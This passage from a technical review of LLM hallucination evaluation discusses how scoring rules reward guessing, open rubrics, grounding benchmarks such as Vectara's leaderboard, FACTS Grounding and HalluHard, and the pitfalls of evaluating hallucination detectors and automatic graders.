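Developers use benchmark scores to choose models, training data and algorithms. If those scores reward guessing, the argument continues, these choices will favour it too. A few specialised hallucination tests cannot correct this while most of the influential scores still reward guessing. Better knowledge or web search will not eliminate the problem either, because a model cannot find some answers, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

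Two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions published by OpenAI.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Wrong / attempts | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Net score | −4.8 | −56.2 |

Accuracy puts o4-mini first, by less than five points, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

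The point about scoring is arithmetic and hard to dispute. Kalai and colleagues also argue that scoring shapes what developers build, but this is harder to establish, and they don't measure it. Their own example also gives some evidence against the claim, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though the model's caution lowered its accuracy, so a developer can resist the incentive. Google similarly released Gemini 4 Argon, whose accuracy on AA-Omniscience was five points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. However, Argon's lower hallucination rate helped it rank much higher in the Intelligence Index, as one would expect if developers do respond to scores and a prominent score has begun to count hallucinations.

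### When a guess is worth making

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L)

| Penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|
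| 0 (accuracy) | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (net score) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −t / (1 − t), the last of which equals −L. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If declining earns 75% of the credit, one should guess only when more than 75% sure.

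The threshold also explains why models A and B swap ranks at L = 3.1. A gives 41 more answers than B, 31 of them right and 10 wrong, so the extra answers are right 75.6% of the time. The threshold at L = 3.1 is 3.1 / 4.1, which is also 75.6%. A scores higher than B when the threshold is below 75.6% and lower when it is above.

Jackson and colleagues consider reducing the penalty in AA-Omniscience from 1 to 0.5, partly because a program that declines everything does so well. A model that attempted every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0. The drawback is that a guess with only a 40% chance of being right would raise the score.

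However, a model that isn't told the penalty for errors can't tell whether wrong guesses will go unpenalized or count heavily against it. If it declines too often, its low score may reflect a wrong assumption about the scoring. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, which are questions that include the scoring rule. For the net score, the question would include a statement that a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. For plain accuracy, it would include a request for the model's best guess.

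AA-Omniscience is only partly open by this standard. Its instructions rank an abstention above an error but don't specify how much better it is, so the threshold could be 10% or 90%. Kalai and colleagues similarly criticize OpenAI's published rules for its models, which rank a correct answer above an abstention, and an abstention above a wrong answer, without assigning a numerical value to each.

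When the instructions included an open rubric with no penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had been the less accurate of the two earlier because it declined more questions, not because it lacked knowledge.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether the choice of score would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination, using the same 4,326 questions and four models. The method was a simple consistency check in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and compares the answers. If they agree, the system gives the first one. If they disagree, it declines. The idea is that a model tends to repeat an answer when it has learned the fact, but its guesses may differ each time.

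The table gives results per 100 questions, first without the check and then with it. The number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

| Model | Right, no rubric stated | Wrong, no rubric stated | Net score, no rubric stated | Right, when told that errors cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 |
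| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 |

With the usual questions, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for the first three models and a third for Claude. But it also removed some right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four. Under an open rubric, the check improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero.

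When the penalty for errors is zero, declining is pointless, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with one in which the model wrote two answers and chose the better. Gemini's rise from 71 to 73 therefore comes from having a second try, and does not show that abstaining can raise accuracy. The experiment also did not adjust for the extra computation needed to generate and compare two answers. The comparison does show that a developer who uses an open rubric no longer has to give up accuracy to adopt this kind of method. It can pick the better guess when the rubric calls for guessing and decline when it does not.

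An "open rubric" both penalises errors and tells the model about the penalty, and the results show the effect of each separately. Penalising errors was enough to make the check look worthwhile, since the check then raised all four net scores even with no rubric in the question. Telling the models about the penalty also helped without the check, as a stated penalty of 1 raised the net score from 43 to 46 for Gemini, from 5 to 18 for GPT-5, from 2 to 22 for Grok and from 7 to 14 for Claude.

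Stating the rule can also reveal knowledge that the usual test misses. Claude's accuracy without the check rose from 37% to 46% when the instructions told it to guess. Gemini's did not change, because it already answered almost every question. So part of the gap between the two in the usual accuracy ranking arose because Claude declined more often.

The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always declined, scoring zero, would have beaten them. At a penalty of 3, a model that followed the rule perfectly would answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right, and its expected score could not fall below zero. The negative scores therefore show that the models were overconfident, failed to apply the rule, or both.

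### Objections to stated penalties

Kalai and colleagues concede that people who use these systems rarely specify how sure an answer must be. A customer who asks a shop about returns does not add that a wrong answer loses three points. A model might do well on open rubrics and still guess when no rule is stated, and evaluators can detect this only by asking questions without a rule. They can leave the rule out and choose a penalty suited to each question, which would test whether the model can judge how serious an error would be. However, people will disagree about the right penalty for each question.

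The objection is weaker for a company that runs its own product, because the company can state in its standing instructions how cautious the assistant should be. An open-rubric test at the same level of caution then measures behavior the company will rely on, provided the model responds to written instructions in deployment as it does in the test.

The scheme's second concession is that it sorts every response into right, wrong or declined, although hedged answers such as "I would guess 1837" fit none of these well. Benchmarks classify such answers differently. HalluLens, as noted earlier, counts them as attempts. AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include an example in which the model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two named philosophers. The instructions class this response as not attempted, although one of the two is right.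 A hedge naming two wrong philosophers would presumably incur no penalty either, which leaves AA-Omniscience open to the uniform hedging described earlier.

The benchmark Humanity's Last Exam reports "calibration error", the average mismatch between a model's stated confidence in its answers and how often they are right. Answers given with 70% confidence, for example, should be right 70% of the time. Calibration error is useful for judging the stated confidence, but Kalai and colleagues show that it cannot replace a hallucination rate. A model that gets every question wrong has a calibration error of zero if it gives each answer 0% confidence, while one that gets every question right with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error and never hallucinates. Some users will also ignore the percentage, so stating low confidence does not protect them from a wrong answer.

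## Whether answers stay true to supplied documents

A test of a model's memory needs an agreed answer to every question. When the model works from supplied documents, graders can instead check its answer against those documents, even if the answer is a summary or a long reply that nobody could have written in advance. This takes more work because graders must check each statement, as one may be unsupported even when the rest follow the documents.

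### Checking one claim at a time

The usual method is to split the answer into claims and check each one for support. Claim-level scoring began with FActScore, a 2023 method for long texts, and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as standard for open-ended answers.

Suppose the shop's search program supplies this passage: "Customers may return unopened headphones within 30 days of delivery. The shop pays refunds to the original card." The assistant replies: "You can return unopened headphones within 30 days. You'll get the refund as store credit, and return postage is free. Happy listening!"

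| Claim in the answer | Passage that bears on it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return unopened headphones | "may return unopened headphones" | supported |
| They have 30 days | "within 30 days of delivery" | supported |
| The refund comes as store credit | "to the original card" | contradicted |
| Return postage is free | none | absent |

"Happy listening!" makes no claim, so it isn't counted. Two of the four claims are unsupported, so the hallucination rate by claim is 50%. Under a stricter rule, the whole answer fails if any claim is unsupported.

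"Contradicted" and "absent" are worth keeping separate even if both count as hallucinations. In the store credit example, the model misread a passage it was given. The free postage claim may be invented, or it may be correct and appear on a page that the search didn't retrieve, in which case the shop should improve its search.

Each step can introduce errors. Splitting an answer removes context, so Fan and colleagues do not split answers that contain code, because a grader who saw only the line that uses a function would think it was invented, even though the answer defines it elsewhere. A grader who reads only part of the document will label supported claims as absent. Graders also differ in how much inference they allow. For example, a strict grader might not accept the assistant's "within 30 days" because it doesn't specify whether the period starts at purchase or delivery.

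Splitting a summary into claims doesn't always make a grader more accurate either. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested automatic checkers on whole summaries and on lists of claims. Across four datasets, splitting raised the balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) of one small checker, MiniCheck-Roberta-L, from 62.5% to 68.8%, but lowered that of the larger Bespoke-MiniCheck from 73.5% to 71.2%.

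### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells search and hallucination-checking software, has run a public leaderboard since 2023 and replaced its test articles in late 2025. Each model now summarises about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens. Roughly half are simple, such as a news article about panic attacks, and half are complex, such as a manual for a computer chip. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary within 20% of the original length.

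Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that count as hallucinated, excluding articles it declined to summarise.

At the launch of the new version, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger model on most other tests, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher than on the old articles, and they rose with the length and complexity of the text.

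Vectara excludes refusals from the hallucination rate, so it also publishes an answer rate, the share of articles that a model summarised. For example, a model might hallucinate in 5% of its summaries of 800 easy articles and 30% of its summaries of 200 hard ones. If it summarises everything, its hallucination rate is (40 + 60) / 1,000 = 10%. If it declines all the hard articles, the rate falls to 40 / 800 = 5%, and readers can tell that it skipped articles only from its answer rate of 80%.

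Vectara's chart of the best models includes only those with an answer rate of at least 95%, which limits the distortion but doesn't remove it. A model that hallucinated in 5% of its summaries and declined 5% of the articles would have a hallucination rate of nearly 10% if it had hallucinated on every article it declined. That difference is large on a leaderboard where the top model's rate is 3.3%.

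The answer rate doesn't show whether a model's answers are very short. A one-line summary rarely errs because it contains only one or two claims, usually the article's most prominent ones. Vectara's instructions set a maximum length but no minimum. The company publishes each model's average summary length, which readers should consider when comparing hallucination rates. But length doesn't show whether a model copied a few sentences from the article word for word, which Tamber and colleagues acknowledge would technically avoid hallucinations.

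### FACTS Grounding

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) disqualifies evasive answers. Google's benchmark has 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document and an instruction to use only that document. The requests ask for a summary, a fact, a comparison or a rewritten text. The researchers left out requests that need mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, so most failures should come from departing from the document.

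In the original version, three language models served as judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They first checked whether an answer met the request, and disqualified it only if all three found that it did not. Each judge then checked whether the document supported every claim that needed support. An answer counted as inaccurate if it was disqualified or had even one unsupported claim. The final score is the share of accurate answers, averaged over the judges.

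One of the paper's examples shows why it matters to check whether an answer addresses the request. A user supplies a company's financial report and asks for the main reasons that revenue fell in the third quarter. The answer is: "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The report fully supports this sentence, but the sentence gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

Disqualification lowered the average scores of the nine models in the first test by between 0.4 and 2.9 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 85.8% to 82.9% and lost first place to Gemini 2.0 Flash, which dropped from 85.6% to 83.6%. The difference between the two models was smaller than the margins of error both before and after disqualification, so the change in ranking means little. The rule may be most useful as a deterrent, since a developer can't raise a model's score by training it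 to be vague.

Google DeepMind (2024) calls the two steps the "Quality judge" and the "Grounding judge". *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which revises the test, describes them in the opposite order, but this can't affect the score because an answer has to pass both. The revision kept the requests but replaced the judge models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google uses more than one judge model because models tend to favour their own answers, by about 3% on average in the original test.

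| | Vectara's leaderboard | FACTS Grounding, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Task | summarise an article | answer a request about a document |
| Material | about 7,700 articles, all private | 1,719 requests, half of them public |
| Grader | one classifier | two language models |
| An answer fails if | the classifier's score is below 0.5 | any claim lacks support, or the answer does not meet the request |
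| Refusals | left out of the hallucination rate | count as failures if the judges disqualify them |
| Main figure | share of summaries with a hallucination | share of accurate answers |

A program that answered every request with "This document makes several points" would have a hallucination rate near zero on Vectara's leaderboard but would score near zero on FACTS Grounding.

However, FACTS Grounding checks only coarsely whether an answer meets the request. An answer that covers three of four important points will probably pass, so the test mostly ignores omissions, which can be dangerous in clinical summaries. FACTS Multimodal, another test in the same suite, handles omissions better. People list the essential facts for each question about an image, and the grader records separately whether an answer covers them and whether it contradicts anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on coverage in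 67.7% of cases and avoided contradictions in 58.8%. GPT-5 passed on coverage less often (59.9%) but avoided contradictions more often (64.7%). An operator could use the same method for documents by listing the points each answer must contain.

### Additions that readers may welcome

Both leaderboards reduce each answer to a pass or a fail, but people often find the decision harder than that. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had 11 people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, mark unsupported passages in 660 summaries by ten models. They used three labels for anything that wasn't fully consistent with the source:

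- "Unwanted" means that the words contradict the source, or add something that neither the source nor general knowledge supports.
- "Benign" means that the source doesn't support the words but common knowledge or logic does, so that a reader would accept them. Adding "in France" to a summary of an article about Lyon would be benign.
- "Questionable" means that the answer to whether it is a hallucination may depend on whom one asks.

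Each summary received the most severe label given to any part of it. The hallucination rate depends on which labels count as hallucinations, as the results for these four models show.

| Model | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 70.5% | 80.3% |

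Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Llama-3.1-8B when only unwanted hallucinations counted and worse when benign ones counted too, because the worst fault in about a fifth of its summaries was a harmless addition. The two models differ by only two or three summaries in the first and last columns, so their ranking is less certain than the effect of the labels. The first column suits an operator whose users welcome background information, but the last is safer for a summary of a contract, where even a true addition may mislead.

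The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose source passages with summaries on which automatic detectors had disagreed. The rates are therefore not estimates of how often these models hallucinate in ordinary use. The passages are also short, mostly between about 100 and 400 words.

The annotators' disagreements limit what any automatic grader can achieve. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.75 when the labels were "consistent" and "unwanted", but 0.58 when "questionable" was a third label and benign additions counted as consistent. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences; before that, agreement was in some cases as low as 0.

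### Giving the grader labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method in which a language model judges summaries with the help of FaithBench's labels. Before the model assesses a new summary, it receives other summaries of the same article, along with the hallucinations that people found in them, the relevant parts of the source and the labels. These examples show which details models tend to get wrong when summarizing the article, and how strict the human annotators were.

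Tamber and colleagues tested FaithJudge on each labelled summary by giving the judge the other nine summaries of the same article and comparing its verdict with the human label. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Its recall was 81% and its specificity 87%, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. The best method without labelled examples reached 68.8%.

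Those figures exclude the two disputed categories, benign and questionable. The judge passed 50 of 84 benign summaries and flagged 38 of 67 questionable ones, so its verdicts on these categories are not very useful.

FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking. Of the 45 pairs of models, FaithJudge ordered 6 differently from the human labels, while Vectara's older leaderboard, which used an earlier version of HHEM, ordered 16 differently. This comparison probably favours FaithJudge, because it judged the same difficult articles that people had labelled, while the leaderboard covered many others.

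FaithJudge requires someone to first label several summaries of every article in the test, so it suits a fixed benchmark better than a shop's changing documents or live traffic. It also missed more hallucinations than it wrongly flagged, and it noticeably undercounted them for three of the weaker models. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from the public leaderboard that uses the method, ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. Those rates include answers that the judge considered invalid, such as a summary that doesn't summarise, so they penalise vague answers, as FACTS Grounding does.

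### Conversations in which the model finds its own sources

In the tests described so far, the model was given a document and answered once. HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests longer conversations in which the model has to provide its own sources. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

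For all subjects except programming, the grader takes up to five claims from each reply, searches the web for the cited source and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Checking only the reference would have missed the error in one of the paper's examples, where a reply cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

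| | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | with web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking alone | with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the four subjects | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Research questions: faulty reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Research questions: content not in the source | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Web search removed most of the faulty references but far fewer of the unsupported details, especially for GPT-5.2. According to Fan and colleagues, the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often cited papers whose full text they had not read. Claude relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to read. With search, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate on legal questions rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Claude's on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

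Claude's 60% hallucination rate can include true statements, because a true statement with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to cite from memory. The averages also mix two units, because the rate for programming is a share of whole replies and the other three are shares of claims. In a check of just over 120 claims, the grader agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about content.

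On the subjects that required citations, error rates also rose in later replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply appeared again later. The models' input for each reply includes the whole conversation, so they may reuse their earlier mistakes as if they were correct. In programming the rate fell, apparently because users' later questions were narrower. A shop whose customers ask several questions in a row should test whole conversations, since testing only first replies could miss errors that the assistant repeats.

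### Why a model can rank high on memory and low on documents

FACTS Grounding is now one of four tests in Google's FACTS suite. FACTS Parametric has 2,104 short questions that the model must answer from memory, FACTS Search lets the model use a search engine, and FACTS Multimodal has questions about images. The overall FACTS Score is the average of the four. Google DeepMind (2025) says that Kaggle, a data-science platform Google owns, keeps the private questions and runs the models itself.

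Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models in December 2025, and some of them ranked very differently from one test to another.

| Model | Grounding | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% (14th) | 57.1% (4th) | 74.8% (4th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% (2nd) | 30.7% (9th) | 60.0% (15th) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% (4th) | 76.4% (1st) | 83.8% (1st) |

OpenAI's o3 came fourth on memory but next to last on documents. This is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error is about two points and related models also did badly. OpenAI's o4-mini came last on Grounding in the same test, and o1-preview and o1-mini had taken the last two places in the original version.

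Both results can be right because the tests reward different behaviour. The memory test requires the model to recall facts it hasn't been given, while the document test requires it to leave out any fact the document doesn't contain, even a true one, because a single unsupported addition makes the whole answer count as inaccurate.

The scoring may widen the gap, because Parametric's accuracy score, unlike AA-Omniscience's net score, does not penalise wrong answers. GPT-5 was right more often than o3 when it answered (64.3% against 58.2%), but o3 ranked higher because it declined 1.9% of the questions and GPT-5 declined 13.3%. Answering readily helps a model in such a test, but in a document test it may lead the model to add information that the source does not contain.

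The most relevant test for an operator is the one that most resembles the product. For the shop's assistant, which receives the return policy with each question, that is Grounding, and o3's result is a serious warning. For a quiz app without search, Parametric matters more. The FACTS Score hides these differences because it is an average, and o3 came fifth overall with 52.0% despite its Grounding result. The leaders still differed by task in March 2026. A newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko reported that GPT-5.2 led Kaggle's Grounding board that month with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the Parametric and Search boards with 78.9% and 85.6%.

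Even two tests that both use supplied documents can rank the same model differently. Gemini 3 Pro was outside the top 25 on Vectara's leaderboard but fourth of 15 on FACTS Grounding, less than a point behind second place. The two comparisons used different models, tasks, graders and treatment of evasive answers, so the published scores can't show which difference matters most. A company that needs summaries of its own manuals would learn more by having a few candidate models summarise those manuals and checking the claims by hand.

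## Hallucination detectors and the errors of automatic graders

Employees can check a few hundred test answers by hand, but a shop's assistant may give thousands of answers a day. A detector scores how likely each answer is to be hallucinated, and the system can withhold high-scoring answers or pass them to an employee. A grader makes the same kind of judgement to measure a model's hallucination rate. One program can do both jobs, but its errors as a detector affect individual customers, while its errors as a grader distort the measured rate. An evaluator who knows how often the grading errors occur can correct for them.

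### Comparing sources, comparing answers and reading internal states

Some detectors, such as Vectara's HHEM, are classifiers that compare an answer with its source. They read only text, so they work with any model, but they need a source document, so they cannot check an answer the model gives from memory. *HalluGuard* (2025) describes a small language model of this kind, which flagged 77.7% of hallucinated answers and passed 90.7% of grounded ones. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 answers were hallucinated, a detector with those rates would catch about 39 of them and raise about 88 false alarms.

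Other detectors extend the two-answer consistency check from the SimpleQA experiment. The model answers the same question several times, and the detector measures how much the answers differ. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, tests whether the extra answers support or contradict the first one. Semantic entropy, which appeared in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

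where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Suppose the shop's assistant answers a question about the return period ten times, and says 30 days six times, 60 days three times and 14 days once. The entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy don't need a source document. SelfCheckGPT uses only the text of the sampled answers, while the usual form of semantic entropy also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them. Both take more computation than methods that use a single answer, and both miss errors the model makes consistently. For example, an assistant that learned last year's return period may give the same wrong answer ten times, in which case the semantic entropy is 0.

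A probe reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers the model computes for each token. Developers usually train a probe on the hidden states of answers that people or a grader have labelled, so that it learns which patterns accompany false answers. Using a probe requires access to the hidden states, which a company has if it runs an open-weight model but normally lacks if it sends questions to another company's model over the internet.

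### How a good AUC can hide poor recall

Researchers usually score detectors by AUC, which here is the chance that a random hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a random non-hallucinated one. But an operator has to choose a threshold, and two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at that threshold. The invented example below compares two detectors on 10,000 answers from a model, 500 of which are hallucinated. The system withholds every answer that the detector flags. Both detectors have an AUC of 0.90 if straight lines join the points on each ROC curve.

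| False positive rate | Sound answers withheld | Recall, detector A | Recall, detector B | Errors among answers shown, A | Errors among answers shown, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 70% | 10% | 1.6% of 9,555 | 4.6% of 9,855 |
| 10% | 950 | 84% | 74% | 0.9% of 8,630 | 1.5% of 8,680 |
| 30% | 2,850 | 88% | 97% | 0.9% of 6,710 | 0.2% of 6,665 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 350 hallucinations and B catches 50. AUC barely reflects this difference because false positive rates below 1% cover only a hundredth of the diagram's area. A detector that caught nothing in that range could still have an AUC of almost 0.99. Recall at a fixed low false positive rate, such as 1% or 5%, shows the difference directly.

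The last two columns give the error rate among the answers that users see, which would be 5% without a detector. A risk–coverage curve plots this rate against the share of questions answered at every threshold. Detector A is better for a shop that wants to answer nearly everything, and B is better for one that can pass a third of its questions to employees. The curve depends on the model as well as the detector, because a more accurate model starts with fewer errors, so evaluators should compare detectors on the same answers.

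*HalluPeer* (2026) illustrates this choice by testing detectors on 1,161 genuine peer reviews of scientific papers, in which annotators had found 20 hallucinations. A version of Qwen3-32B trained for the task found all 20, but its false positive rate was 22.1%, so an editor would have to read 272 flagged reviews. Claude Opus 4.7, given only instructions, found 17 with a false positive rate of 0.3%, leaving about 20 reviews to read. An editor who must catch every hallucination might accept the longer list, but most live products could not. With only 20 hallucinations in the sample, the difference of three could also be chance.

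Published results often use lenient thresholds. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a detector found 66% to 88% of hallucinations on three sets of questions, but with a false positive rate of up to 30%. The paper recommends checking the 30% limit against the consequences of unnecessary warnings.

*HALLUGUARD* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports recall at stricter false positive limits of 5% and 10%. Its detector, unrelated to the classifier of the same name, has the model write ten answers and calculates a score from the hidden states. It had the highest or nearly the highest recall at both limits on all three benchmarks in that comparison, while the probe SAPLMA caught noticeably fewer hallucinations at 5%. Recall at these limits is more informative than AUC, but a 5% false positive rate is still high for many products. In the example above, it would mean 475 false alarms for 500 hallucinations.

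### Why published scores disagree

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenHalDet* that most detector scores are not comparable, because researchers use different models, prompts, settings and datasets. They built a common test in which 16 detectors score the same answers, drawn from 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini graded each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. The table shows the AUC of six detectors on answers by Llama-3.1-8B.

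| Detector | What it reads | General questions | Answers from retrieved documents | Summaries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | the model's own estimate | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT | text of several answers | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | several answers and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its own words | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
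| SAPLMA | hidden states | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| CCS | hidden states | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The highest-scoring detectors used hidden states, but so did CCS, which was little better than guessing. Perplexity, which needs only one answer and its token probabilities, often matched or beat more elaborate methods. No family of detectors led on every task and model, and none did well on summaries.

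The test limits what an operator can conclude in two ways. Li and colleagues trained and tested probes such as SAPLMA on separate parts of each dataset, so a company would probably need labelled answers from its own product to get similar results. They also left out classifiers that compare an answer with its source, which may be the obvious choice for a shop whose system already retrieves its return policy.

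Two careful studies can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also tested semantic entropy and perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Semantic entropy had a higher average AUC than perplexity (0.76 versus 0.73), but in OpenHalDet it scored well below perplexity on general questions. The studies used different sets of questions and sampled different numbers of answers per question (ten in one, five in the other).

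They also treat abstentions differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, and OpenHalDet excludes them. *CHORD* (2026), which proposes another detector, counts them as not hallucinated. If a model gets 60 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 20, the hallucinated share is 40%, 25% or 20% under the three rules. A detector that simply flagged the words "I don't know" as hallucination would be marked correct on those responses under the first rule and wrong under the last.

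The labels can be a larger problem. Many studies compared each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order, and labelled the answer hallucinated if it scored below 0.3. If the reference is "within 30 days of delivery", the false answer "within 60 days of delivery" shares four of five words, scores 0.8 and counts as correct. The true answer "you have a month after it arrives" shares no words with the reference and counts as hallucinated.

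*The Illusion of Progress* had three people judge 200 answers, deliberately including many on which ROUGE-L and a model grader disagreed. Each method found 96% of the wrong answers, but only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L labelled wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the model grader. Including so many disputed cases makes ROUGE-L look worse than it would on ordinary answers.

Many detectors scored lower when the grader's labels replaced the ROUGE-L labels. The AUC of perplexity on one set of Mistral-7B's answers fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that is a percentage of the lower score. As a percentage of the original score, the drop is 31%. The effect depended on the model. Averaged over three datasets, perplexity's AUC fell by 0.17 on Mistral's answers but rose by 0.01 on Llama's.

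Answer length explains part of the inflation. A correct 20-word answer that contains a two-word reference scores only 0.18 on ROUGE-L, so the label "hallucinated" partly reflects length. A detector that responds to length will therefore appear to detect falsehoods. Simple measures of answer length did as well as some of the elaborate detectors in the study.

HALLUGUARD's scores also depend on the labels used. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, its AUC for one model was 0.85 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.72 with labels from a model grader. It still scored higher than competing methods with both sets of labels.

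Some benchmarks also let a detector score well by comparing the wording of answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that four of six popular datasets include both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the model's input. Their program, which compares only the wording of the two answers and uses no data from the model, reached an AUC of 0.98 on one of these datasets, HaluEval. A probe with a similar score on HaluEval may have learned nothing about when a model is wrong.

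The two datasets without this flaw were HaluBench and RAGTruth. On HaluBench, two supervised probes, SAPLMA and the researchers' own, reached an AUC of about 0.91, while methods trained without labels were near chance. On RAGTruth, all 22 methods had AUCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than guessing. Li and colleagues report AUCs of up to 0.84 on RAGTruth.

The labels may account for this gap too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used the verdicts of RAGTruth's human annotators, while Li and colleagues had each model they tested write new answers, which GPT-4o-mini then graded. RAGTruth's annotators finished in 2024, so they can only have judged answers by older models. The probes in PARALLAX may therefore have read the hidden states of a model that did not write the answer, which would make the task much harder.

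Small samples can also make detector rankings unreliable. In *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), a simple comparison of words across sampled answers had an AUC of 0.84 on one small model, ahead of SelfCheckGPT at 0.72 and semantic entropy at 0.69. But AUC compares hallucinated answers with correct ones, and the model answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly. The study's 95% intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide, too wide to rank most of the detectors.

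*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues) lists the properties that a benchmark for detectors should have and reports that no existing benchmark has them all. A company choosing a detector has good reason to test the candidates on its own labelled answers and compare their recall at a false positive rate it could accept.

### Recovering the true rate from a grader's verdicts

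Most of these studies, and many of the hallucination rates in the previous sections, depend on a language model as the grader. Its errors do not simply cancel out. Let *h* be the true hallucination rate and *f* the share of answers that the grader flags. The flagged answers include the hallucinated ones that the grader catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake:

f = h × recall + (1 − h) × (1 − specificity)

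Collecting the terms that contain *h* gives

f = h × (recall + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

h = (f + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

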